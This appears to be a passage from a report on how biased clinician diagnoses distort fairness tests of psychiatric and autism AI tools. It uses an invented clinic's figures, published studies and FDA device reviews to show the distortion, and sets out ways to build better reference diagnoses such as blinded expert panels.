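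An evaluator should write down more than the name of the pass mark, because the result can also depend on which errors count, which groups to compare, whether to measure gaps in points or as ratios, how large a difference to tolerate and which clinicians to use for comparison. For a decision aid at the invented clinic, the written standard might require that the false positive rate rise by no more than one percentage point in any group and fall by at least five points for Black patients, and that sensitivity not drop in either group. The clinic would then test the tool again after a year, with the blinded experts' 5% as the target.

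If doctors using each tool had the same error rates as the tool itself, A would meet these conditions and B would not. With a tolerance of zero and no required gain for Black patients, the outcome would reverse. Both sets of conditions sound reasonable, and someone who had already seen the results could write the one that favored their preferred tool.

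## What biased diagnoses do to a fairness test

A fairness test that treats biased diagnoses as correct can fail an accurate tool and pass a biased one. We can see this in the invented clinic because we know which of its patients truly have schizophrenia.

### A model that copies and a model that is always right

The clinic's doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in 220 of 1,000 White patients and 340 of 1,000 Black patients. In each group, 180 of those diagnoses were correct, and the doctors missed 20 other patients who had schizophrenia.

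Suppose a model reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly. Scored against those diagnoses, it has 100% sensitivity and no false positives in either group, so it meets equalized odds. Yet it wrongly diagnoses schizophrenia in four times as many Black patients as White patients.

Suppose another developer builds a model that is always right. It diagnoses the 200 people in each group who have schizophrenia. Among the 220 White patients with the label, it diagnoses the 180 who have the disorder, so its measured sensitivity is 82%. Among the 340 Black patients with the label, it also diagnoses 180, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. The evaluator will conclude that the model misses almost half of Black patients with schizophrenia, although it misses none.

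| | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model, scored against the labels | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying model, true performance | 90% | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Always-right model, scored against the labels | 82% | 53% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Always-right model, true performance | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The always-right model's small false positive rates come from the 20 patients in each group whose schizophrenia the doctors missed. The test counts the model's correct diagnoses of these patients as errors.

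A developer who believed this result would probably lower the model's cut-off for Black patients. To raise measured sensitivity from 53% to the 82% measured for White patients, the model would have to diagnose about 98 more of the Black patients labeled with schizophrenia. But it already diagnoses every labeled patient who has schizophrenia, so all 98 would be people who don't have it. A perfect model would now wrongly diagnose 12% of the Black patients without schizophrenia, yet it would score better on the fairness test.

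### Calculating what a test will show

Real tools are neither perfect nor exact copies. For a tool with known error rates, the result an evaluator will see in each group is:

observed sensitivity = [p × S<sub>t</sub> × S<sub>r</sub> + (1 − p) × F<sub>t</sub> × F<sub>r</sub>] / [p × S<sub>r</sub> + (1 − p) × F<sub>r</sub>]

Here p is the share of the group that truly has the disorder. S<sub>t</sub> and F<sub>t</sub> are the tool's true sensitivity and false positive rate, and S<sub>r</sub> and F<sub>r</sub> are those of the reference diagnosis. The numerator is the share of the group that both the tool and the reference diagnose, and the denominator is the share that the reference diagnoses. For the always-right model and the clinic's Black patients, the numerator is 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the denominator is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the model's sensitivity measured against the reference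 diagnosis is 53%.

A shorter version of the same formula explains where the distortion comes from. If c is the share of positive reference diagnoses that are correct, then:

observed sensitivity = c × S<sub>t</sub> + (1 − c) × F<sub>t</sub>

In the clinic, c, the share of diagnosed patients who have the disorder, is 82% for White patients and 53% for Black patients. For Black patients, measured sensitivity is therefore a weighted average, with 53% of the weight on the tool's true sensitivity and 47% on its false positive rate. A tool can raise this score by diagnosing more patients who don't have the disorder.

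Each of the three tools that companies offered the clinic actually identifies 90% of patients with schizophrenia in both groups. When scored against the labels, each appears to identify about 75% of White patients and between 53% and 56% of Black patients. Tool B, which wrongly diagnoses the most Black patients (18%), scores highest for that group, at 56%, while Tool A, which wrongly diagnoses the fewest (12%), scores lowest, at 53%.

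### When the tool and the doctors make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the tool's errors and the doctors' errors are independent, given whether a person has the disorder. Among people who have it, the tool must be equally likely to miss someone whether or not the doctors did. Among people who don't, the tool must be equally likely to diagnose someone whether or not the doctors did.

This assumption makes a large difference. A tool with the same error rates as the doctors, but whose mistakes fall on different patients, would have a measured sensitivity of 75% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The copying model misdiagnoses just as many patients in each group, but it scores 100% for both because it makes its mistakes on the same patients as the doctors.

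Independence is a doubtful assumption for most psychiatric tools, since many use the diagnosing clinician's notes or are trained on that clinician's labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) makes the opposite assumption, that a model's only information about the truth comes from the labels. It proves that a model can then satisfy a fairness criterion when measured against the labels while violating it when measured against the truth.

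Suppose a developer trains a model on the clinic's labels and adjusts it until it has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both groups, measured against those labels. If the model has learned only from the labels, it will diagnose schizophrenia in 80% of labeled patients and 10% of the others, whether or not their labels are correct. Of the 800 White patients without schizophrenia, 40 have the label and 760 don't, so the model wrongly diagnoses 32 + 76, or 108. Of the 800 Black patients without schizophrenia, 160 have the label and 640 don't, so it wrongly diagnoses 128 + 64, or 192. The developer can correctly report that the model meets equalized odds on the clinic's records, but its true false positive rate is 13.5% for White patients and 24% for Black patients.

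Enforcing equalized odds on biased labels can also rule out the best available model. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes a simulation in which researchers reversed 40% of the labels in the majority group and a different share in the minority group. Measured against these labels, the most accurate possible classifier had a sensitivity and specificity of 60% in the majority group and different values in the minority group. It therefore failed equalized odds, so a program that enforced equalized odds on those labels could not produce it.

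### Random errors and biased errors

Some label errors don't reverse a fairness test's verdict. Label noise is random if mistakes fall on patients by chance and at the same rate in every group. Suppose the clinic's doctors wrongly diagnosed schizophrenia in 12.5% of the patients without it, whatever their race. They would label 280 people in each group as having schizophrenia, 180 of them correctly, and the always-right model's measured sensitivity would be 64% in both. The test would make the model look much worse than it is, but it would correctly find no difference between the groups.

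Random noise can still hide a real difference. If a tool detected schizophrenia in 90% of White patients and 60% of Black patients who had it, and wrongly diagnosed it in 5% of patients without it in each group, these noisy labels would shrink the measured gap from 30 percentage points to about 19. An evaluator who allowed a gap of up to 20 points would pass the tool.

Equal error rates among doctors don't guarantee a fair test if the disorder is more common in one group. In the version of the clinic where 341 Black patients have schizophrenia and the doctors are equally accurate with both groups, 90% of the doctors' schizophrenia labels are correct for Black patients, compared with 82% for White patients. Scored against these labels, the always-right model would seem to miss more White patients.

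Label bias means that clinicians' diagnoses are wrong more often in one group than another, or wrong in a different direction. Petersen and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for errors that are systematic within a group, because a model trained on them learns the wrong rule. If errors are random within a group, a model can still learn the right rule, though it needs more data. Evaluators need to watch for both kinds of error, because random errors that are more common in one group can distort the comparison between groups even when the model is sound.

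### People nobody assessed

A missing diagnosis differs from a wrong one because no clinician made a judgment, but developers usually count a person with no recorded diagnosis as healthy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a label may then record a lack of testing instead of a lack of disease. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) points out that an algorithm can't distinguish a patient who has never had heart failure from one whose heart failure is in another hospital's records. The same is true of a past episode of mania.

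Missing labels instead distort the false positive rate and the share of a model's diagnoses that match the records. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new mothers in each group have depression, and that clinicians diagnose 45% of the White mothers who have it and 27% of the Black mothers, the shares diagnosed among the Michigan mothers with symptoms. The records will show 90 White and 54 Black mothers with depression, all correctly diagnosed. A model that is always right diagnoses 200 in each group. Its measured sensitivity is 100% in both, but its measured false positive rate is 12% for White mothers and 15% for Black mothers. Only 45% of the White mothers it diagnoses have a recorded diagnosis, compared with 27% of the Black mothers. The model therefore appears to overdiagnose Black mothers, and a developer who raised its cut-off for them would leave more of them untreated.

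Sensitivity measured against clinicians' diagnoses is accurate only if the model finds undiagnosed cases as easily as diagnosed ones. That is unlikely, because clinicians tend to diagnose the obvious cases. A model that finds only those can score well on sensitivity in every group and still miss most of the people clinicians miss.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied how unequal testing affects models trained on the results. They define undertesting as testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

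In their analysis, undertesting caused no gap in AUC if the two groups had the same characteristics and the same risk for any given characteristics, because a model couldn't tell the groups apart. If the groups' characteristics differed, the gap depended on which group clinicians undertested. In simulations, it grew as clinicians missed more cases in the higher-risk group, but never exceeded 0.01 when they missed cases in the lower-risk group. Gaps also grew when the signs of the condition differed between groups, as they may in psychiatry. For example, girls with ADHD may more often be inattentive than hyperactive, so a model that learns mostly from diagnosed boys may rely on the wrong signs.

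Chang and colleagues also examined 417,923 admissions of White and Black patients at one American hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive seven of nine common tests, such as blood counts and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove undertesting, since the comparison didn't account for how sick the patients were.

Unequal testing can cause large errors even when the test itself is good. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that British patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney disease. A standard prediction model trained on the records therefore underestimated risk in people without diabetes. The researchers estimated that testing these people as often as people with diabetes would have produced 1.55 times as many diagnoses as the model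 predicted. Their estimate assumes that the disease only gets worse and that the tests are always right, neither of which would suit depression.

### The algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from general medicine. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

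The algorithm was fair when tested against its label, because Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health, they found that Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrollment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' need. Removing the difference in health at that score would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

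The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs and one flare-ups of chronic conditions. All three models predicted all of these outcomes reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy measures did little to distinguish them. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost label, 21.0% under the avoidable-cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-condition label. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

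Obermeyer and colleagues' conclusion that label biases are fixable may be too optimistic for psychiatry. They counted chronic conditions from recorded diagnoses, which could also be biased, but they could check the count against blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements that don't depend on a clinician's opinion. Schizophrenia and depression have no such measurements. The closest substitutes are the patient's own account and a more careful clinical assessment, and a biased interviewer can distort the assessment.

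### Three labels for depression

*Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) tests what happens in psychiatry when the label changes. Developers rarely consider the patient's account. Tonge and Adams cite a review of 19 studies that used health records to predict depression, and only one of those studies defined depression by self-report.

They used the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centers and similar clinics from 2012 to 2019, taking each patient's first visit with a valid PHQ-9 score. They then trained the same kind of model on three labels:

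- Provider-coded: a clinician had entered a diagnosis code for depression.
- Patient-reported: the patient scored 26 or 27 on the PHQ-9, out of a maximum of 27.
- Concordant: the patient had both the code and the extreme score.

Clinicians' codes and the questionnaire identified very different groups of patients. Clinicians had entered a depression code for 19% of patients, while 43% scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. Of the 1.3% who scored 26 or 27, only 44.5% had a depression code. A score that high requires reporting almost every symptom nearly every day, including thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of days.

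Clinicians may not have missed depression in all of the other 55.5%. Some of these patients may have had another disorder, such as PTSD, that explained their symptoms better, and the PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks. But even if something else explained the symptoms of half the uncoded patients, clinicians would have failed to record depression in more than a quarter of the people who reported the most severe symptoms.

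The three models performed almost equally on the usual measure, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64, but the choice of label changed which predictors were most influential. An anxiety diagnosis and being unmarried were in the top five for all three models. Being recorded as White was in the top five only for the model trained on provider codes, as were smoking and being female. The other three predictors were younger age and the two blood pressure readings for the patient-reported label, and younger age, not having hypertension and being heterosexual for the concordant label.

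The most likely explanation is that race affects whether a clinician records depression more than it affects whether a patient reports it. This fits the Michigan results, in which clinicians diagnosed a smaller share of the Black mothers who had symptoms. It also fits an experiment described by Tonge and Adams, in which physicians were less certain of their diagnosis when a simulated patient with probable depression was Black.

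The evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. An AUC of 0.62 is not far above guessing, and the influence of each predictor in such a weak model may not carry over to a good one. Tonge and Adams chose single decision trees because people can inspect them, but small changes in the data can change the structure of a single tree. The provider label also covered 19% of patients and the patient-reported label only 1.3%, so race might have dropped out of the top five partly because the model had far fewer cases to learn from. Of the patients whom the patient-reported model flagged in the final test, only 3% had the extreme score. Lowering the cut-off to 20 raised the model's sensitivity from 28% to 49%, but the study does not report how the predictors ranked at that cut-off.

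Self-report has its own errors. The clinics' data contained only total PHQ-9 scores, so the researchers couldn't check whether each patient's answers matched the criteria for major depression. Some groups may also report low mood on a form more readily than others. Tonge and Adams found that the label changes what a model relies on, but they didn't report the models' sensitivity or false positive rate by race, so their study doesn't show how large a fairness gap results. An evaluator with the same records could score one tool against all three labels, separately for each group, to see whether the size or direction of the gap depends on the label.

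### Whether the records can reveal the cause

Petersen and colleagues argue that an evaluator who finds a gap between groups cannot tell from observational data alone whether the tool or the labels caused it, because biased labels and a real difference in illness can look identical. They add that equal performance on a test set is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be equally accurate in every group.

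An evaluator also can't assume that biased labels explain a tool's apparent unfairness. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reanalyzed COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. But the records show only arrests, and police may arrest Black people more often for the same offense. Fogliato and colleagues therefore assumed that enough White defendants had reoffended without being arrested to make the true reoffending rates equal. Under this assumption, the disparities grew for most of the ways these hidden reoffenders could have been spread across high and low scores. The result depends on which people have the wrong labels as well as how many do, and the records show neither.

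Software meant to determine whether a fairness gap comes from the model or from noisy labels can mislead. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an audit that classifies each gap by its main cause, relying partly on data columns that the auditor has chosen as stand-ins for a patient's group. The audit can name only one cause, so when the researchers planted both in a small validation test, it attributed the gap to the model in four of six runs and to the labels in two. When they gave it an unsuitable stand-in, it reported no material disparity in five of six runs, although the bias was still there. In a larger test, it wrongly attributed the gap to the labels in 12 runs, which would have led an investigator to check the data when the model was at fault.

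The researchers recommend choosing and justifying the stand-ins before the audit and treating its result as a ranking of possible explanations. Even then, an evaluator cannot determine from the clinic's own records whether the always-right model missed 160 Black patients or the doctors wrongly diagnosed them. Finding out requires someone other than the clinic's doctors to diagnose at least a sample of the patients.

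## Building a better reference diagnosis

Experts who re-diagnose a sample of patients also make mistakes, and those mistakes may affect one group more than others. The table compares the main ways to obtain a reference diagnosis. An evaluator can combine them, for example by giving every patient a questionnaire and sending a few hundred cases to a panel.

| Reference diagnosis | Cost | What it fixes | How it can still be biased |
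|---|---|---|---|
| Record codes | Almost nothing | Nothing, since these are the routine diagnoses | They contain all the clinicians' errors and omissions |
| Self-report scale | A few minutes of the patient's time | Removes the clinician's judgment | Groups may answer differently at the same severity |
| Structured interview | A trained interviewer for an hour or more | Makes every interviewer cover the same criteria | The interviewer sees the patient and interprets the answers |
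| Expert panel | Two or more experts per case | Reduces one clinician's chance errors | Panelists may share a stereotype or rely on biased notes |
| Blinded expert panel | A panel, plus editing every record | Also limits the effect of knowing the patient's group | Some cues survive editing, and some context doesn't |
| Longitudinal expert diagnosis (LEAD) | A panel, plus months of follow-up | Catches disorders that become clear only with time | Later notes may repeat the first diagnosis |
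| Later outcomes | Months or years of follow-up | Doesn't depend on one assessment | Outcomes also reflect unequal care |

### Structured interviews

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, scored five language models against SCID diagnoses of 555 people. The models read transcripts of a separate interview that asked about stressful experiences but not symptoms. This kept the reference diagnoses separate from the text the models read, an advantage over scoring a model against the diagnosis of the clinician who wrote the notes.

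The best model for depression, GPT-4.1 Mini, gave the right answer for 86% of participants. But only 81 of the 555 had major depression, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 86% for White participants and 82% for everyone else. Such a gap can arise because depression is more common in one group, so it isn't evidence of unfairness without each group's sensitivity and false positive rate. The "everyone else" category also combined several small groups that may differ.

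Better statistics would not remove any bias that SCID interviewers share with ordinary clinicians, as those in Cincinnati did.

### Questionnaires and measurement invariance

A questionnaire avoids the clinician's judgment, but only if the same score means the same severity in every group. Researchers call this property measurement invariance. They test it with a model in which a person's answer to each question depends on how severe the person's depression is:

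answer to question i = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> × severity + random error

Here b<sub>i</sub> is how much the answer to a question rises as depression gets worse, and a<sub>i</sub> is the starting level for that question. The questionnaire is invariant if each question has the same a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> in every group. If only the b<sub>i</sub> match, researchers can compare how strongly severity relates to something else in each group, but not the groups' average scores.

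A small difference in how people answer a questionnaire can change who screens positive. Suppose that people in one group answer the PHQ-9's question about feeling down one point lower than equally depressed people in another group, perhaps because they describe distress in physical terms. Someone who would otherwise score 10 scores 9 and does not screen positive. Judged against the PHQ-9, an accurate tool that diagnoses this person would appear to be wrong, and it would appear to overdiagnose that group.

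Studies of the PHQ-9 have mostly found little bias between demographic groups. Patel and colleagues (2019) analyzed answers from more than 31,000 adults in US national health surveys and found that the questionnaire worked similarly across sex, race and ethnicity, and education. Some smaller studies have found individual questions that work differently between groups, though the effect on the total score tends to be small.

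These tests estimate severity from the answers themselves. If people in one group play down every symptom in proportion to its b<sub>i</sub>, their answers will be identical to those of a group that is truly less depressed, and no analysis of the questionnaire alone can distinguish the two. An evaluator needs outside evidence, such as interviews with a sample of patients from each group who have the same score.

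A questionnaire also can't replace diagnosis when the main question is whether a patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. It is most useful for depression and anxiety, where the criteria largely concern what the patient feels. Even for those conditions, researchers often rely on clinicians' diagnoses. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (2024), Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues tested an AI system on recorded interviews with 73 people, for whom they had collected both questionnaire scores and clinical diagnoses. They noted that clinicians disproportionately diagnose African Americans with psychotic disorders, but they still tested the system's fairness against the clinical diagnoses alone. They then adjusted its cut-offs for each group until its error rates against those diagnoses were more equal. If the diagnoses were biased, the adjustment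 could have made the system more biased.

### What patients' reports revealed about knee pain

A 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis is the clearest example of patients' reports revealing something that experts' grades missed. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the study reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did on a 100-point scale. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of this gap, so most of the extra pain seemed to come from outside the knee, for example from stress.

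The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict each patient's reported pain, then tested it on 1,295 other people. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, so the X-rays contained signs of painful disease that the standard grades missed. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for much less of the gap, though still more than the grades did.

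If the network's scores replaced the grades in a simple rule for considering knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether those patients would benefit. The scores explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used.

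Developers of psychiatric tools can also train on patients' reports, as Tonge and Adams did for depression, but the parallel with knee pain is imperfect. Patients are the best judges of their own pain, though not always of whether they have had a manic episode. An X-ray image also doesn't depend on what the radiologist believes, while a psychiatric note contains only what the clinician asked about and chose to write down. An audio recording of the consultation is closer to an X-ray, though the clinician still chose the questions.

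### Following patients over time

Some psychiatric diagnoses become clear only after months or years. A patient who appears to have schizophrenia at first hospital admission may later have an unmistakable manic episode. *Diagnostic Shifts During the Decade Following First Admission for Psychosis* found that clinicians can still misclassify patients more than two years after the first admission. It recommends reassessing the diagnosis at every follow-up.

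*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of methods that use more information than one interview can provide. In 1982, Leckman and colleagues introduced the "best-estimate" diagnosis, in which expert clinicians review interviews, medical records and relatives' accounts and then agree on a diagnosis. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer built on this in 1983 with the LEAD standard (longitudinal, expert, all data), which he proposed as a way to check the accuracy of a structured interview. Under LEAD, experts make the diagnosis using every available source, including information that emerges after the first assessment.

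Swedish child psychiatrists have used LEAD in this way. In *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, two senior clinicians read each child's complete record for the six months after the first visit. They diagnosed the child independently, then discussed the case and reached agreement every time. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire*, two researchers separately rated 30 randomly chosen cases and reached a kappa of 0.92 for depression. As in Cincinnati, high agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

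LEAD can preserve clinician bias in at least four ways:

- Later clinicians may repeat the first diagnosis, and the panel may treat the repetition as confirmation.
- Patients need follow-up to qualify. *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist* required records covering at least six months, along with either three more visits, significant information from a teacher or an assessment by a senior clinician. If one group leaves care sooner, the LEAD sample will underrepresent it.
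- The rules for combining evidence can favor one disorder. *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, which checked English hospital diagnoses against full psychiatric records, ranked schizophrenia above bipolar disorder and depression when assigning a lifetime diagnosis. Such a ranking could preserve a mistaken schizophrenia diagnosis even if the patient later has clear mood episodes.
- The experts usually know who the patient is.

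AI developers have begun using LEAD references. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to use a few short written answers to rate how much support a person needs. In a separate group of 212 people, its ratings correlated strongly (0.82) with the average rating of two or three psychotherapists. But the therapists were also given the participants' written answers, so some of the agreement may come from the model and the therapists using similar text. The therapists also saw each person's sociodemographic details. A fairness test against their ratings couldn't detect a bias that they shared with the model.

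### Running a blinded panel

The blinded panel, which the Cincinnati and six-site studies used, is the strongest option for testing whether knowing a patient's race changes a diagnosis. An evaluator who wants to run one should:

1. Draw cases at random from everyone the clinic assessed, whatever diagnosis they received. At the invented clinic, a panel that reviewed only the 340 Black patients diagnosed with schizophrenia could find the 160 wrong diagnoses, but not the 20 patients whose schizophrenia the doctors missed.
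2. Collect the same material for every case, including answers to a fixed set of questions about depression and mania.
3. Ask editors who won't rate the cases to remove names, places, descriptions of appearance and anything else that signals the patient's group. They should also remove earlier diagnoses and most drug names, because a prescription for an antipsychotic suggests what the first doctor thought.
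4. Give each case to two raters from different backgrounds, and rotate the pairs. The raters should not have treated the patient or seen the tool's answer.
5. Have each rater record a diagnosis and a level of confidence before discussing the case. Keep these first answers even if the pair later agrees, and send unresolved cases to a third rater.
6. After the diagnosis, ask each rater to guess the patient's group and explain the guess. Asking beforehand would draw attention to the very thing the editors tried to hide.

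Racially mixed pairs of raters let the evaluator check whether diagnoses depend on the rater's own background, which is impossible if all the raters are White. Mixed pairs won't cancel out a stereotype that both raters hold, as Black and White psychiatrists seemed to in Loring and Powell's experiment.

If half of the patients in 200 cases are Black, raters who can't tell a patient's race will guess it correctly about 100 times. Guessing 120 correctly would be very unlikely by chance, so the evaluator would have to assume that the blinding had partly failed. The evaluator would then compare the diagnoses in cases where raters felt sure of the patient's race with the diagnoses in the rest.

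An evaluator can also use the raters' first answers when scoring the tool, by calculating its error rates on all the cases and again on only those where both raters independently agreed. If a gap in error rates between groups appears only in the disputed cases, the reference diagnosis may be the cause.

A panel has to review many cases to measure small gaps between groups. Suppose the invented clinic sends 200 randomly chosen patients from each group to a panel that makes no errors. About 160 in each group won't have schizophrenia. The panel would estimate the doctors' false positive rate as 20% for Black patients, give or take six percentage points, and 5% for White patients, give or take three. That is precise enough to establish the doctors' 15-point gap, but tool A's gap is only six points, and its margin of error would also be about six. If each rater took half an hour per case, this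 test would require 400 hours of expert time, not including time spent editing records.

For rarer disorders, most randomly chosen cases would help little in estimating sensitivity. The evaluator can oversample patients whom the clinic or the tool diagnosed, as long as each case is weighted by the number of patients it represents. For example, if the panel reviews half the diagnosed patients and a tenth of the others, each reviewed patient counts as two in the first group and ten in the second. This method is efficient, but a single missed case among the undiagnosed patients would count as ten, which could change the estimated sensitivity substantially.

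### What blinding can't fix

Some cues to a patient's race or sex remain after editing. A patient may mention a church, a hairstyle, a historically Black college or a shopkeeper who was suspicious of them, and each detail might seem harmless. Sex is even harder to hide, because pregnancy, menopause and some medications appear throughout a record. A simple text classifier is a stricter test for remaining cues than the raters are, because it can detect patterns that no reader would notice. But a cue that only software can detect is unlikely to bias a human panel.

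Removing cues can also remove context needed for a correct diagnosis. If the editors delete a patient's neighborhood, the panel could mistake a realistic fear of the police for a delusion. The editors could replace the neighborhood with a neutral description, such as "police often stop people in his area." Some clues to race would remain, but the panel would have the fact it needs. An evaluator unsure which approach is better could give the edited and unedited versions to different raters. A difference between their diagnoses would show that the removed details matter, but not which version leads to the correct diagnosis.

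The Cincinnati researchers rewrote patients' speech in the neutral style of a newscaster. This hides dialect, but it could also make disorganized speech, a symptom of schizophrenia, seem coherent. Editors may also rewrite some patients' speech more heavily than others', so they should mark incoherent passages rather than correct them.

The most serious limit of a panel is that the notes it reads may omit symptoms the doctor never asked about. The invented clinic's doctors wrongly diagnosed schizophrenia in 160 Black patients. If the doctor never asked about mood in 60 of these cases, the panel would read about hallucinations, find no mood symptoms and agree with the doctor. It would count 260 Black patients with schizophrenia instead of 200, and estimate the doctors' false positive rate among Black patients at about 14% instead of 20%. A tool reading the same notes might make the same 60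 mistakes, and the test would count them as correct.

Re-reading the records can't fix this. Someone has to interview the patients again, or at least a random sample of them, and ask every one about depression and mania. They should do it soon, because a patient who has recovered may not remember an episode clearly. The Cincinnati panel had transcripts of SCID interviews, which put it in a better position than a panel that reads only ordinary notes.

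### Expert references in autism tools

Autism tools provide the best examples of expert references in use, because companies have taken several through FDA review and researchers have begun testing others for fairness.

Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, studied 639 toddlers in Illinois who were already receiving help for developmental delays. A psychologist, a developmental therapist and a speech-language pathologist made the reference diagnoses after reviewing questionnaires from parents and therapists and videos of each child's assessment. They diagnosed autism in 80% of the children. The researchers then built an algorithm from the questionnaires and two standard instruments (an interview with the parent and an observation of the child), using data from 426 of the children to develop it and the other 213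 to test it.

In the test group, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84%. False positives were more common in boys, White children, children without cognitive delays and children whose parents had already suspected autism. The original instruments tended to overdiagnose autism in children generally, but the study doesn't show that they overdiagnosed it in one racial group while the algorithm underdiagnosed it in that same group.

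Kaat and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that the algorithm may underdiagnose children from minoritized groups. Only 41 children in the test group did not have autism, so a specificity of 84% means six or seven false positives. The algorithm wrongly flagged one Black child and no girls. Evidence of underdiagnosis would be missed cases rather than a lower false positive rate, and the algorithm missed proportionately more boys than girls. The results for children with cognitive delays are more worrying, because they had more missed diagnoses as well as fewer false positives.

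The cut-off also affected the balance between missed cases and false positives. The algorithm sorted children into likely autistic, likely not autistic and in need of further evaluation, but the fairness analysis counted the last group as not autistic. Using the lower cut-off, which would count them as autistic, raised sensitivity from 90% to 98% and lowered specificity from 84% to 78%. A clinic that referred these children for a full assessment would therefore miss few autistic children.

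The researchers conclude that the algorithm carried forward biases in the original instruments, because both failed similar fairness criteria. Bias in the reference diagnosis could also explain these failures. The experts saw the children on video, so they knew each child's sex and could often tell the child's race, and they based their diagnoses on the same instruments and questionnaires that the algorithm used. Blinding is much harder here than with a written record, because the experts need to see a child's eye contact and gestures to make the diagnosis.

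The FDA reviewed Cognoa's autism diagnosis aid, now called Canvas Dx, in 2021. It combines answers from a parent and a clinician with analysts' ratings of home videos. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study* reproduces the FDA's summary of the trial, which included 425 children aged 18 months to just under six years at 14 American sites. A specialist first diagnosed each child. A second specialist then reviewed the medical history and a video in which the first specialist had been told not to reveal any conclusions. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided.

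This design guards against one specialist's unusual opinion but not a bias that the specialists share. If two specialists both overlook autism in a girl, they agree and the review ends. The FDA's clinical summary doesn't report results by race or sex. The trial also required families to have functional English at home, so it couldn't show how the aid performs for children whose families speak little English.

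The aid gave a definite answer for only 135 of the 425 children, or 32%. Among those, it correctly identified 63 of 64 autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in 56 of 71 others, which gives the widely quoted sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 79%. But only 52% of all 122 autistic children received a positive result. FDA reported 15 false positives among 303 children without autism, or 5%, but the rate was 21% among those who received an answer. A fairness evaluation of this aid would need to compare how often it gives an answer as well as how often the answer is right, because a tool could have equal sensitivity in two groups among the children it classifies and still leave far more children in one group without a result.

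EarliTec's EarliPoint test tracks where toddlers look while they watch videos. FDA (2025) describes a trial in which 475 children aged 16 to 30 months received both the test and an expert diagnosis. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity was 81%. When the company counted only the 335 children whose clinicians were certain of the diagnosis, sensitivity rose to 78% and specificity to 85%. The same counts imply a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 68% for the other 140 children.

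The lower figures could mean that the device is less accurate on subtle cases, that the clinicians were wrong about some of them, or both. If clinicians are less certain about girls or Black children, the device would look less accurate for those groups even if it read their eye movements equally well. Dropping uncertain cases would hide the problem, because it leaves out the children who are hardest to diagnose. FDA's summary doesn't give results by race or sex, or show which children were in the uncertain group.

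FDA's rule for this class of device, finalized in the Federal Register in 2022, requires companies to measure sensitivity and specificity against "a reference method of diagnosis," but it doesn't require them to hide the child's group from the experts or to report results by race or sex.

### Should usefulness define the diagnosis?

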